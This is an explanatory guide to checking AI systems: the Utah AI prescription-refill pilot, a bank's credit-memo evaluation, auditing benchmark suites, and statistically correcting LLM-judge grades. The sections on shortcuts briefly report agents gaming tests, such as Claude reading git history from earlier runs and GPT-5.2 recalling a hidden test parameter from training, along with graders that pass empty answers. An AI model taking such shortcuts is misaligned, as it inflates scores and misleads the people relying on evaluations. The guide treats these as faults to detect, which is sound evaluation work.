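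Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah said in a presentation that the risks in the disagreements were generally mild and that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If so, no system could get through 100 cases without a disagreement. A pilot therefore needs a definition of a serious error before it starts, and a rule for what happens when a physician finds one.

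Medical organisations have objected to the later stages. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic, and the state replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The American College of Physicians opposes renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request can be when someone notices a worsening condition or a side effect. Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". These objections apply more to drugs for diabetes or depression than to acne creams.

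### What 100 and 500 clean cases would show

Suppose Nolla's physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then about 3 divided by the number of cases, or 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%, which means 10,000 prescriptions could still include 60 errors.

A review could easily miss rare harms. The table gives the chance that it finds no instance of an error that occurs at a given rate, assuming the cases are independent and physicians recognise every error.

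| True error rate | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Less than 0.01% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | About 30,000 |

Suppose one patient in 1,000 receives a cream that is unsafe for them, perhaps because they are pregnant and the system failed to ask. The first 500 cases would probably contain no such patient. Testing the system on invented patients with known risks would make more sense than waiting for a real one.

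Physicians probably miss some errors. Dividing the upper bound by the catch rate corrects for this, as with the bank's defect rate. Physicians caught about 30% of errors when they edited AI-drafted replies to patients. At that catch rate, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10% after 100 cases with no errors found, or 2% after 500. Planting a few faulty prescriptions during the first stage would show which catch rate to use.

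The weekly sample is even less likely to stop a particular mistake. If the system issued 400 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 20 (illustrative figures), 95% would go unchecked. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the first week's sample would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. Over four weeks that chance would fall to about 2%, but by then around 80 patients would have received a faulty prescription. Returning to full approval after any major change to the model would be safer, since the 500 clean cases came from the old version.

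### Credit memos at a global bank

Banks face a similar problem with documents that inform loans. In EnterpriseVal's pilot, analysts at a global bank uploaded company filings, research and internal figures, and an AI system drafted a section of the credit memo with citations. An analyst then edited the draft. Ali and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, both now out of date.

The bank agreed two thresholds for each quality before it saw the results. A system that misses the outer threshold is rejected. One that meets the inner threshold on everything can expand without extra controls, and anything in between gets conditional approval, for example with more review. These are the main results from human graders:

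| Measure | Outer threshold | Inner threshold | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | Above 65% | Above 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate | Below 10% | Below 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Expected points included | Above 50% | Above 55% | 99% | 96% |
| Breaches of credit policy flagged | Above 75% | Above 80% | 80% | 95% |

Citation precision is the share of cited passages that the paragraph uses. The graders counted a passage as used if the paragraph reflected any part of it, so the 88% figure is based on a lenient standard.

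The last row covers a separate step that checks the draft against the bank's credit policy. One instruction forbids presenting an undrawn credit line as a source of repayment. A fluent memo could break this instruction while citing every figure correctly, so credit specialists have to help write the criteria. Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80% where the scoring rule required more than 80%, which would have put it in the conditional group.

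That verdict means little without a sample size, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot recorded no sample sizes, confidence intervals or agreement between graders. If the 1.6% hallucination rate came from 2 unsupported sentences in 125, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 5.7%, and Gemini 2.5 would not reliably meet the 5% threshold. If it came from 16 in 1,000, the interval would run from 1.0% to 2.6%, comfortably below the threshold. Both intervals would be wider if errors cluster within memos. For measures with a five-point gap between the thresholds, such as citation precision, the paper recommends about 196 units.

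Some graders also knew which outputs came from the AI. The pilot covered one bank and didn't establish that the two models ran under the same conditions, so it can't show which model is better. It also didn't measure what share of errors the analysts caught. The results are an encouraging first measurement, but too limited to justify reducing the analysts' review.

Agreeing the thresholds in advance was still useful. In another of the bank's projects, it revealed that the original design had the model grading its own hallucinations. In a third project, the bank estimated that AI would cut the work of rewriting a procedure from 27.4 hours to 2.9, but nobody graded the accuracy of the rewritten procedures. Ali and colleagues point out that a faster rewrite could omit a step required by regulations without anyone noticing.

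### Which rules require measurement and which require approval

The law reserves some decisions for licensed people, who must then approve every AI output. Prescribing is one such decision, as Dinsmore notes, so Doctronic needed an exemption before its AI could act alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to an AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only with the agency that regulates the profession, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Without an agreement for such an adjustment, a company can't decide by itself that 500 clean cases are enough to stop asking a physician.

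Banking rules emphasize measurement more. Ali and colleagues match their records to British and American supervisory guidance on model risk, which covers validating models and monitoring them in use. This guidance doesn't require an analyst to approve each AI-drafted memo, though a bank's own credit policy may.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to meet measurement duties, such as those on accuracy and monitoring after launch, and to let people oversee the system and intervene. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies, so a memo on a corporate loan would usually fall outside these duties, however large the loan.

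Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The randomised trial relied instead on research ethics approvals and an independent safety board for oversight. The board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial, but it did not approve individual treatments.

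## Spot-checking an evaluation suite

Experts can read only a small part of what an AI system produces, so most teams judge the rest by the system's score on an evaluation suite. People write the suite's tasks, reference answers and grading rules, and sometimes get them wrong.

Faults in evaluation suites appear to be common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which are evaluation suites that many developers share. The audit found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%. Maths tasks had the lowest rate of major issues (13.2%) because they usually have a numeric answer and a simple grader. Tests of medical skills (41.5%) and of safety and alignment (42.2%) had the highest rates. These rates are rough because the auditing software can make mistakes, but they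 suggest that a suite with complicated grading needs more checking than one with numeric answers.

### Faults and how to find them

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts the faults in tests of AI agents into four groups: errors in the reference solution, the grading, the instructions and the agent's environment. For a spot check, it helps to split the grading errors in two, because rejecting valid work lowers the score and accepting bad work raises it. Shortcuts, which let a model pass without doing the task, also raise the score. The examples in the table are invented for the online shop's refund suite.

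| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | The task doesn't say whether to refund the delivery charge | Two people solve the task from the instructions alone and compare results |
| Wrong reference answer | The suite expects €40 where the policy gives €45 | Someone works out the answer before seeing the reference |
| Grader rejects valid work | The program looks for "refund issued" and fails "I've sent your money back" | Run several different correct solutions through the grader and read failed transcripts |
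| Grader accepts bad work | The program passes any message that contains "40.00" | Run empty and deliberately wrong outputs through the grader and read passed transcripts |
| Broken environment | The test version of the payments system is offline | Run a known correct solution from a clean start |
| Shortcut | A file from an earlier run contains the answer | Read passed transcripts, especially unusually short ones |

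Ambiguity is easy to miss because the task's writer already knows what it means. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader checks only one folder, an agent can follow the instructions and still fail. A reviewer should therefore write down what the instructions require before reading the grader's code.

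A team looking for wrong reference answers can start with the questions that strong models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and manually reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong reference answers, both in the same high-school exam. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

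*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more elaborate check of medical questions, done entirely by AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 chose its own answer to each of 612 questions before it rated the official key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every key Claude had flagged. It upheld 125 of the 136 flags. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve tested models by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. The faulty keys would have made little difference to someone choosing between the models, but they might have led a hospital that required a minimum score to reject a model that deserved to pass.

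Graders also need a rule for answers they can't read. In a multiple-choice test, a program extracts a letter from the model's answer, which is difficult when the model rambles. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing only the rule for unreadable answers moved accuracy by as much as 22 percentage points on identical outputs. Three models that always gave a clear letter weren't affected, so the choice of rule can change which model ranks first.

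Bad work can also pass for mundane reasons. TauBench, a test of customer service agents, once counted empty responses as successes, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A team can catch this kind of fault in a minute by submitting an empty response. To catch subtler faults, someone has to read the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

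Shortcuts can be harder to recognise because the final output looks right. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an advantage by reading the git history (a log of code changes) left behind by earlier attempts. A model may also remember a published solution from its training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Passes on apparently impossible tasks therefore deserve as much attention as failures on easy ones.

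### Reading the transcripts

Programs can run reference solutions and submit empty outputs, but most of the other checks require someone to read what the agent did. That person needs the task, the full transcript and the final state of the environment. They should grade the work before they see the automated grade, then explain any difference.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, offer a simple way to record the explanation. They audited 150 attempts that automated graders had failed, all by agents that operate websites and desktop software. Each attempt received one of four labels:

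- The agent really failed.
- The agent succeeded, but the grader rejected its work.
- The task was broken, so nobody could have completed it.
- The recorded evidence was too thin to tell.

The audit put 122 attempts in the first group, 16 in the second, 7 in the third and 5 in the last. In one of the 16, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. A reader can label passed attempts in a similar way, replacing the middle two groups with "the grader accepted bad work" and "the agent used a shortcut". If many attempts fall into the last group, the team should record more, such as screenshots and each tool's responses.

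When an agent fails a task, Anthropic checks whether the failure seems fair, meaning that the reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. Sometimes this requires a policy decision. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules and failed the task as written. Anthropic thought its solution was better for the customer, but an airline might disagree. Whoever is responsible for the policy should settle such a case, and the team should add the decision to the grading rules.

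A reader can often stop partway through a long transcript. *AI Evals* suggests noting the first thing that goes wrong, because later errors tend to follow from it. It also recommends that people annotate at least 30 transcripts before an AI suggests any problems, since the AI's guesses can bias their judgment.

AI models can still reduce how much people have to read. In the computer-use audit, two models from different companies labelled all 150 attempts. People then read the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed and a stratified sample of 30 of the 76 on which the models agreed, leaving 46 unread.

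### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every item in the suite has the same chance of selection. For a stratified sample, the team divides the suite into groups, such as passes and failures, and draws at random from each. With either method, the team can make an estimate for the whole suite because it knows each item's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly.

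A targeted sample consists of items that look suspicious, such as tasks that every model fails. It usually turns up more faults per hour of reading, so it is better for repairing a suite. But the fault rate among suspicious items doesn't show how many faults the other items contain.

Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, used both kinds of sample in a study of chat assistants that retrieve old conversations. Two people reviewed 125 of the 877 answers that had automated grades. Of these, 100 were picked at random and 25 were chosen because the grade was unresolved or especially important to the results. The reviewers' settled grades differed from the automated ones in 7 of 99 definite comparisons (7%) in the random sample and 7 of 21 (33%) in the chosen one. Pooling the samples would give 12%, which isn't a sound estimate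 of the disagreement rate for all 877 answers or for the suspicious ones.

The reviewers saw all 125 answers in one shuffled packet and didn't know why each had been included. This is worth copying because a reviewer who knows an answer is suspect may look harder for faults.

Five of the disagreements came from one question. The assistant had said it found nothing relevant, then offered general advice that happened to include the right answer. The automated grader accepted this, but the human graders didn't. The sample therefore contained fewer independent mistakes than disagreements. A team whose suite runs each task 20 times should draw a random set of tasks and read one or two attempts at each, because reading all 20 attempts at a broken task would reveal the same fault 20 times.

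Targeted checks can also miss faults they weren't designed to find. If a team reads only failed attempts, every correction it makes will raise the score or leave it unchanged, because it never sees attempts that were wrongly passed. Dong and colleagues' computer-use audit has this limitation, so it can estimate how many attempts were wrongly marked as failures but not how many were wrongly marked as successes.

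### How many items to inspect

The upper bound of about 3/n from Utah's prescribing pilot also applies to a clean sample of a suite. If a share p of the items are faulty, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a reader finds no faults in 60 items, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, and after 300 clean items it could be as high as 1%. In the computer-use audit, none of the 24 failure verdicts from WorkArena, a test of office software, turned out to be wrong, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

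Solving the same equation for n shows how many items a team has to read to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With a fault rate of 2%, n is 149. One fault is enough to prove that the suite needs work, but it gives a very poor estimate of how much. To estimate the rate to within a margin m, the team needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

A team that expects a rate near 10% and wants an estimate within 5 percentage points needs to check about 138 items. The required sample size depends on that initial guess. If the true rate were 20%, the same precision would take about 246 items.

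The next table shows what these samples would cost, assuming five minutes per item and $105 an hour, as in the shop's earlier spot check.

| Aim | Items | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 5% if no faults appear | 60 | 5 | $525 |
| Estimate a rate near 10% to within 5 points | 138 | 11.5 | $1,208 |
| 95% chance of finding a fault at a 2% rate | 149 | 12.4 | $1,304 |
| Upper bound of 1% if no faults appear | 300 | 25 | $2,625 |

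A small suite needs a smaller sample, because each task the team reads is a larger share of the suite. If 4 of 200 tasks are faulty, reading 105 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Estimating a rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points requires reading about 82 of the 200. For a suite of 50 tasks, reading them all is simpler.

As with the prescriptions, the team has to divide the upper bound by the reader's catch rate. If the reader catches 70% of errors and finds none in a sample of 60, the upper bound is about 7% instead of 5%.

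Li and colleagues ran a check of this size on the simulated medical records in their neurological test. When a model ordered a medical test, software had to match the order to the right result in the patient's record. The researchers inspected 100 random orders and found 95 correct matches. In three of the others, the software released results it shouldn't have, and in two it failed to release results it should have. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so the check rules out a badly broken simulation but can't show that errors are rare.

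### Weighting a stratified sample

Suppose the shop's suite has graded 1,000 refund transcripts, passing 900 and failing 100 (illustrative figures). A random sample of 120 would contain only about 12 failures, too few to learn much about them. The shop instead inspects 60 passes and 60 failures:

| Automated grade | In the suite | Inspected | Wrong grades | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 900 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
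| Fail | 100 | 60 | 15 | 25% |

To estimate the error rate for the suite, the shop weights each group by its share of the 1,000 transcripts:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

Dividing the 18 wrong grades by the 120 transcripts would give 15%, more than twice the weighted estimate. Failures make up half the sample but only a tenth of the suite, so the unweighted figure gives their high error rate far too much weight.

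The standard error of the weighted estimate is

√(0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95/60 + 0.1² × 0.25 × 0.75/60) ≈ 0.026

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 12%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the passes, because there are so many of them. If the shop wants a more precise overall rate, it should read more passes, even though they contain fewer errors. A simple random sample of 120 would in fact have been slightly more precise overall, with a standard error of about 0.023. The equal split is useful because it shows that the grader is wrong about one failure in four, which is the figure the shop needs if it plans to repair the grader.

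The results imply about 45 wrong passes and 25 wrong failures in the whole suite. These errors partly cancel out in the overall pass rate, and the shop can use the estimates to correct that rate. But either kind of error can still mislead anyone who relies on individual grades, for example to decide which conversations need a follow-up.

### What audits of well-known suites found

Most published audits of well-known suites have targeted suspicious items, so their fault rates aren't comparable with one another.

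| Suite | Items examined | How the auditors chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (reproducing published research) | Tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 failed | Targeted | Grading errors in 9 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 138 of 500 | Targeted: OpenAI's o3 didn't solve them consistently | 59.4% flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro (longer software tasks) | 286 of 731 | Targeted: an automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249 broken |
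| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 321 of 2,500 | All text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 30% contradicted by published research |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 69 of 5,406 | Targeted: 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key | 63 wrong keys |
| Five computer-use benchmarks | 150 failed attempts | Stratified, from failures only | 15.3% of failures wrong |

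CORE-Bench shows why it helps to change one thing at a time. Grading fixes and a new scaffold (the software through which a model uses its tools) together raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%. When the benchmark's makers replaced their scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the score rose to 78%. The grading fixes added the other 17 points, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the new scaffold.

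The makers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader marked answers wrong for tiny rounding differences. After reading Claude's answers, the makers marked eight tasks as correct and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer available online. They reviewed only failures, so the audit could not have lowered the score.

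The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 an automated score of 77.78% and a score of 95.5% after manual review of its failures. The other entries have only automated scores, so the fair comparison is between 77.78% and the runner-up's 62.22%. Using 95.5% would exaggerate Claude Opus 4.5's lead, since nobody has checked the runner-up's failures in the same way.

METR's suite had the threshold fault that penalised models for following instructions. METR uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a wider clean-up that removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that were easy to exploit. METR doesn't say how many tasks had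 each problem or describe a sampling method, so these figures aren't an estimate of the suite's fault rate. In the new version, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR also added 73 tasks, so the repairs can't account for all of that change.

SWE-bench Verified had already been through human review in 2024, when software engineers examined 1,699 problems from an older suite, three to a problem, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the suite were limiting progress. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name.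 In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features that the instructions didn't mention.

The 59.4% applies only to those 138 problems. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the whole suite. That share is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. The audit also could not show how often the tests accept a bad fix to a problem that o3 solved every time. OpenAI also found that the leading models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the suite and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

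OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents investigated the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the suite was broken and retracted its earlier recommendation to use it.

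A score of 80.3% is suspiciously high. If 34% of the tasks are broken, as the engineers concluded, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only 66%, so a model that scored 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the suite. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so the agents may have been worse at spotting tests that are too easy to pass.

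The makers of Humanity's Last Exam designed it so that the best models of the time would fail. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the research company FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions with an AI research agent and outside experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the other 20% were correct depended on interpretation. FutureHouse covered every text-only question in these subjects, so its result avoids the selection problem of a targeted sample, but it can't be extended to the exam's maths or history questions. The exam's makers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

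Ríos traces the errors to how the makers selected questions. A question could enter the exam only if leading models got it wrong, and a correct answer is almost certain to be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The selection removes 760 of the 950 sound questions but none of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Careful review could have caught many of the faulty questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that experts had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of vetted questions.

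The same effect can appear in a company's own suite. If the shop keeps only the tasks its assistant fails, to make the suite harder, it will gradually collect the tasks with broken graders.

The MMLU audit shows that a targeted search can be very precise and still miss a lot. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Liang Yue and Eric Vance examined questions where all 12 models chose the same answer and the key differed. The key was wrong in all 63 cases they could resolve. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and economic output. The key's answer was that both would fall, while the models answered that net exports would fall and output would stay the same.

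But the comparison also included 85 wrong keys that an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected. All 12 models disagreed with only 34 of these keys, so the search caught 40% of them. Dividing the 63 errors by that rate suggests about 158 wrong keys in total, or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate is rough because it assumes the errors in the earlier review were typical. A random sample would give a more reliable one, but with about 3% of keys wrong, reviewers would have to check over 30 questions on average to find each wrong key.

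### When to check the suite

A new suite needs the most checking before its first use. The team should run a reference solution through every task to confirm that the task is possible, and submit empty and wrong outputs to every grader. It should then decide what fault rate it will accept and, after that, read a random sample of at least 60 tasks, or all of them if the suite is small.

An evaluation suite needs another check when the model changes, even if the suite stays the same. When CORE-Bench was new, the best agents scored around 20%, and its makers say the grading faults were much less apparent. Claude Opus 4.5 exposed them by solving tasks correctly in ways nobody had anticipated. *AI Evals* recommends spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change. That leaves about a minute per output, which is enough for a short chat reply but not for an agent's transcript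 with dozens of steps. The team could start with a random sample and then read the tasks on which the old and new models got different grades, since those determine which model looks better.

After changing graders, a team can run the old and new graders on the same saved outputs, so that any difference comes from the grading alone. When Knight and colleagues replaced their automated grader, 94 of 872 definite grades changed, and 84 of those went from incorrect to correct. A team that had changed its model at the same time could have mistaken the more generous grading for a better model. Reviewers can read the outputs whose grades changed to see which grader is right, and should also read a few whose grades stayed the same, in case both graders are wrong.

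A sudden rise in the score is a reason to read passing attempts. The model may have improved, but it may have found a shortcut, or an update may have made the grader more lenient. When the score stops rising, the failures are more informative. Anthropic considers a task that the best models fail in 100 out of 100 attempts more likely to be broken than too difficult. When the score is close to 100%, there are few failures to read, and any remaining faults in the suite are probably among the passes.

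Repairing tasks changes what the score means. If the shop fixes ten tasks and tests only its new assistant on the repaired suite, it can't compare the result with last month's score. It should give the suite a new version number and run the old assistant on it as well. Rerunning older models isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

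In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every public leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. A company could keep the same record for a private suite and also note how it chose the items it inspected, so that nobody later mistakes the fault rate among 50 suspicious tasks for that of the whole suite.

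## Using a small human sample to correct automated grades

A spot check shows how often automated grades are wrong. If the reviewer read a random sample, the same human grades can also correct the overall score. When a model grader scores too high, a team can use the sample to estimate the average excess and subtract it, without discarding the grader or paying people to read every transcript.

### Why high agreement can still give a wrong score

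Suppose the shop's model grader has passed 80% of 2,000 refund transcripts. A reviewer then grades 100 of them, picked at random, without seeing the automated grades. These are the illustrative results:

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 72 | 8 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 18 |

The automated grader and the human reviewer agree on 90 of the 100 transcripts, and Cohen's kappa is 0.72, above the 0.6 that Ali and colleagues require. But the grader passed 80 transcripts and the reviewer passed 74. Eight of the grader's errors raised the score and two lowered it, so the score is 6 points too high. If there had been five errors in each direction, agreement would still be 90%, but the score would be correct.

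Small details of a grader's prompt can push its errors in one direction. These prompts often include a few graded answers as examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers to questions about videos fixed and changed only the share of examples marked "yes". Using mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one test and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. An equally large majority of "no" examples had no comparable effect. Balancing the examples removed the false increase in accuracy, but the grader's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable. The experiment used one model to write the answers and one to grade them, so other graders may behave differently.

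The size of the shift also depends on the system under test. In the table, the grader passes 97.3% of the transcripts that deserve to pass (its sensitivity) and fails 69.2% of those that deserve to fail (its specificity). If a share θ of a system's transcripts deserve to pass, the grader will pass

θ × 0.973 + (1 − θ) × 0.308

A system with a true pass rate of 74% scores 80%, while one with a true rate of 90% scores about 91%. As in Penda's study of clinic visits, grading errors shrink the gap, here from 16 points to less than 11, even though the grader has the same error rates for both systems. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.67 here.

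A comparison can be badly wrong when the grader is less accurate on one system's answers than on the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two model graders mark answers to multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers when the answers were Gemma's. One had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

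### The prediction-powered estimate

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap automated grades with a few human ones. To use it, a team:

1. runs the model grader on all N outputs and takes the average grade
2. picks n outputs at random and has people grade them without seeing the automated grades
3. subtracts the human grade from the automated grade on each of the n outputs and averages the differences
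4. subtracts that average excess from the average in step 1

If f is the automated grade and h the human grade, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

corrected rate = mean of f over N − mean of (f − h) over n

For the shop, the excess is (8 − 2)/100, or 6 points, so the corrected pass rate is 80% − 6% = 74%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is. The expected excess in a random sample is the same as in the whole set, so subtracting the sample's excess cancels the bias on average. A poor grader only makes the estimate less precise.

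The uncertainty has two parts, one from the 2,000 automated grades and one from the 100 differences. The differences are +1 for eight transcripts, −1 for two and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.10 − 0.06². The standard error is therefore

√(0.80 × 0.20/2,000 + (0.10 − 0.06²)/100) ≈ 0.032

and the 95% confidence interval is 74% ± 6.3 points. (The formula treats the two parts as independent. Since the 100 transcripts are among the 2,000, the true interval is very slightly narrower.)

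Without the automated grades, the same 100 human grades would give 74% ± 8.6 points. Matching the narrower interval would take about 184 human grades. At five minutes each and $105 an hour, the extra 84 would cost $735.

This correction saves a useful but modest amount of human grading. Ali and colleagues include it in EnterpriseVal so that a company can evaluate hundreds of outputs while paying for tens of expert grades. For the shop, a grader that agrees with people 90% of the time makes 100 human grades as informative as 184, not 2,000. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Running the grader on a million transcripts would only narrow the interval to ± 6.1 points, while another 300 human grades would narrow it to ± 3.5.

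A tuned version of the method, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the automated grades get. It starts from the human average and adds a correction:

mean of h over n + λ × (mean of f over N − mean of f over n)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 uses only the human grades. The best value for the shop is about 0.76, which gives ± 6.0 points and makes the estimate as precise as one from about 203 human grades alone, instead of 100. When N is very large, n human grades combined with the automated grades give about the same precision as roughly n/(1 − r²) human grades alone, where r is the correlation between automated and human grades.

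An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate a model grader's sensitivity and specificity from human labels. The estimator then combines them with the raw pass rate:

(pass rate + specificity − 1) / J = (0.80 + 0.692 − 1) / 0.665 ≈ 0.74

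The estimate is the same, but Chen and colleagues' variance formula gives an interval of ± 8.5 points, barely narrower than the interval from the human grades alone.

### Comparing two systems

With the older estimator, reusing error rates across systems can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected, although it lets a team measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity once and avoid further human grading. In Fiedler's biology test, reusing one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, further from the truth than the uncorrected scores.

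With separate human labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimates of the gap, 14.9 and 13.7 points, were about three times the real one. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when J is this low, and reporting the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with confidence intervals.

If the shop wants to compare its current assistant with a cheaper one, people should grade a random sample from each. With 100 human grades per assistant and independent samples, each score has an uncertainty of 6.3 points, so the uncertainty in the difference is √2 × 6.3, or about 9 points. The shop could detect a large decline but not a difference of 4 points. Using the same customer requests for both assistants may reduce this uncertainty, because difficult requests then lower both scores.

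### What the correction depends on

The human sample has to be random, because checking only the answers that the automated grader failed can only raise the score. A stratified sample also works if the team weights it as in a spot check.

People and the automated grader have to grade the same outputs, and those outputs have to come from the system whose score the team is correcting. The automated grader also has to stay the same throughout, including its model version, prompt and examples. Knight and colleagues adopted a new grader that would have raised the score by 8.5 points with no change in the answers.

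The corrected score is only as good as the human grades. If the reviewer overlooks a wrongly quoted deadline, it will count that transcript as a pass. The correction also fixes only the average, not the grades of individual transcripts.

The benefit disappears when the grader disagrees with people too often. Suppose the grader had wrongly passed 16 of the 100 transcripts and wrongly failed 10. The corrected rate would still be 74%, but the interval would be ± 10.1 points, wider than the ± 8.6 from the human grades alone. PPI++ would give the grader less weight and narrow the interval to ± 8.3. In this example, the original method stops helping once the grader disagrees with people on about 19% of transcripts.

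The limit is stricter when nearly all outputs pass, because human grades then vary little and their average is already fairly precise. At a true pass rate of 95%, even an automated grader with no overall bias would have to disagree with people on fewer than about 4.5% of outputs to improve the estimate.

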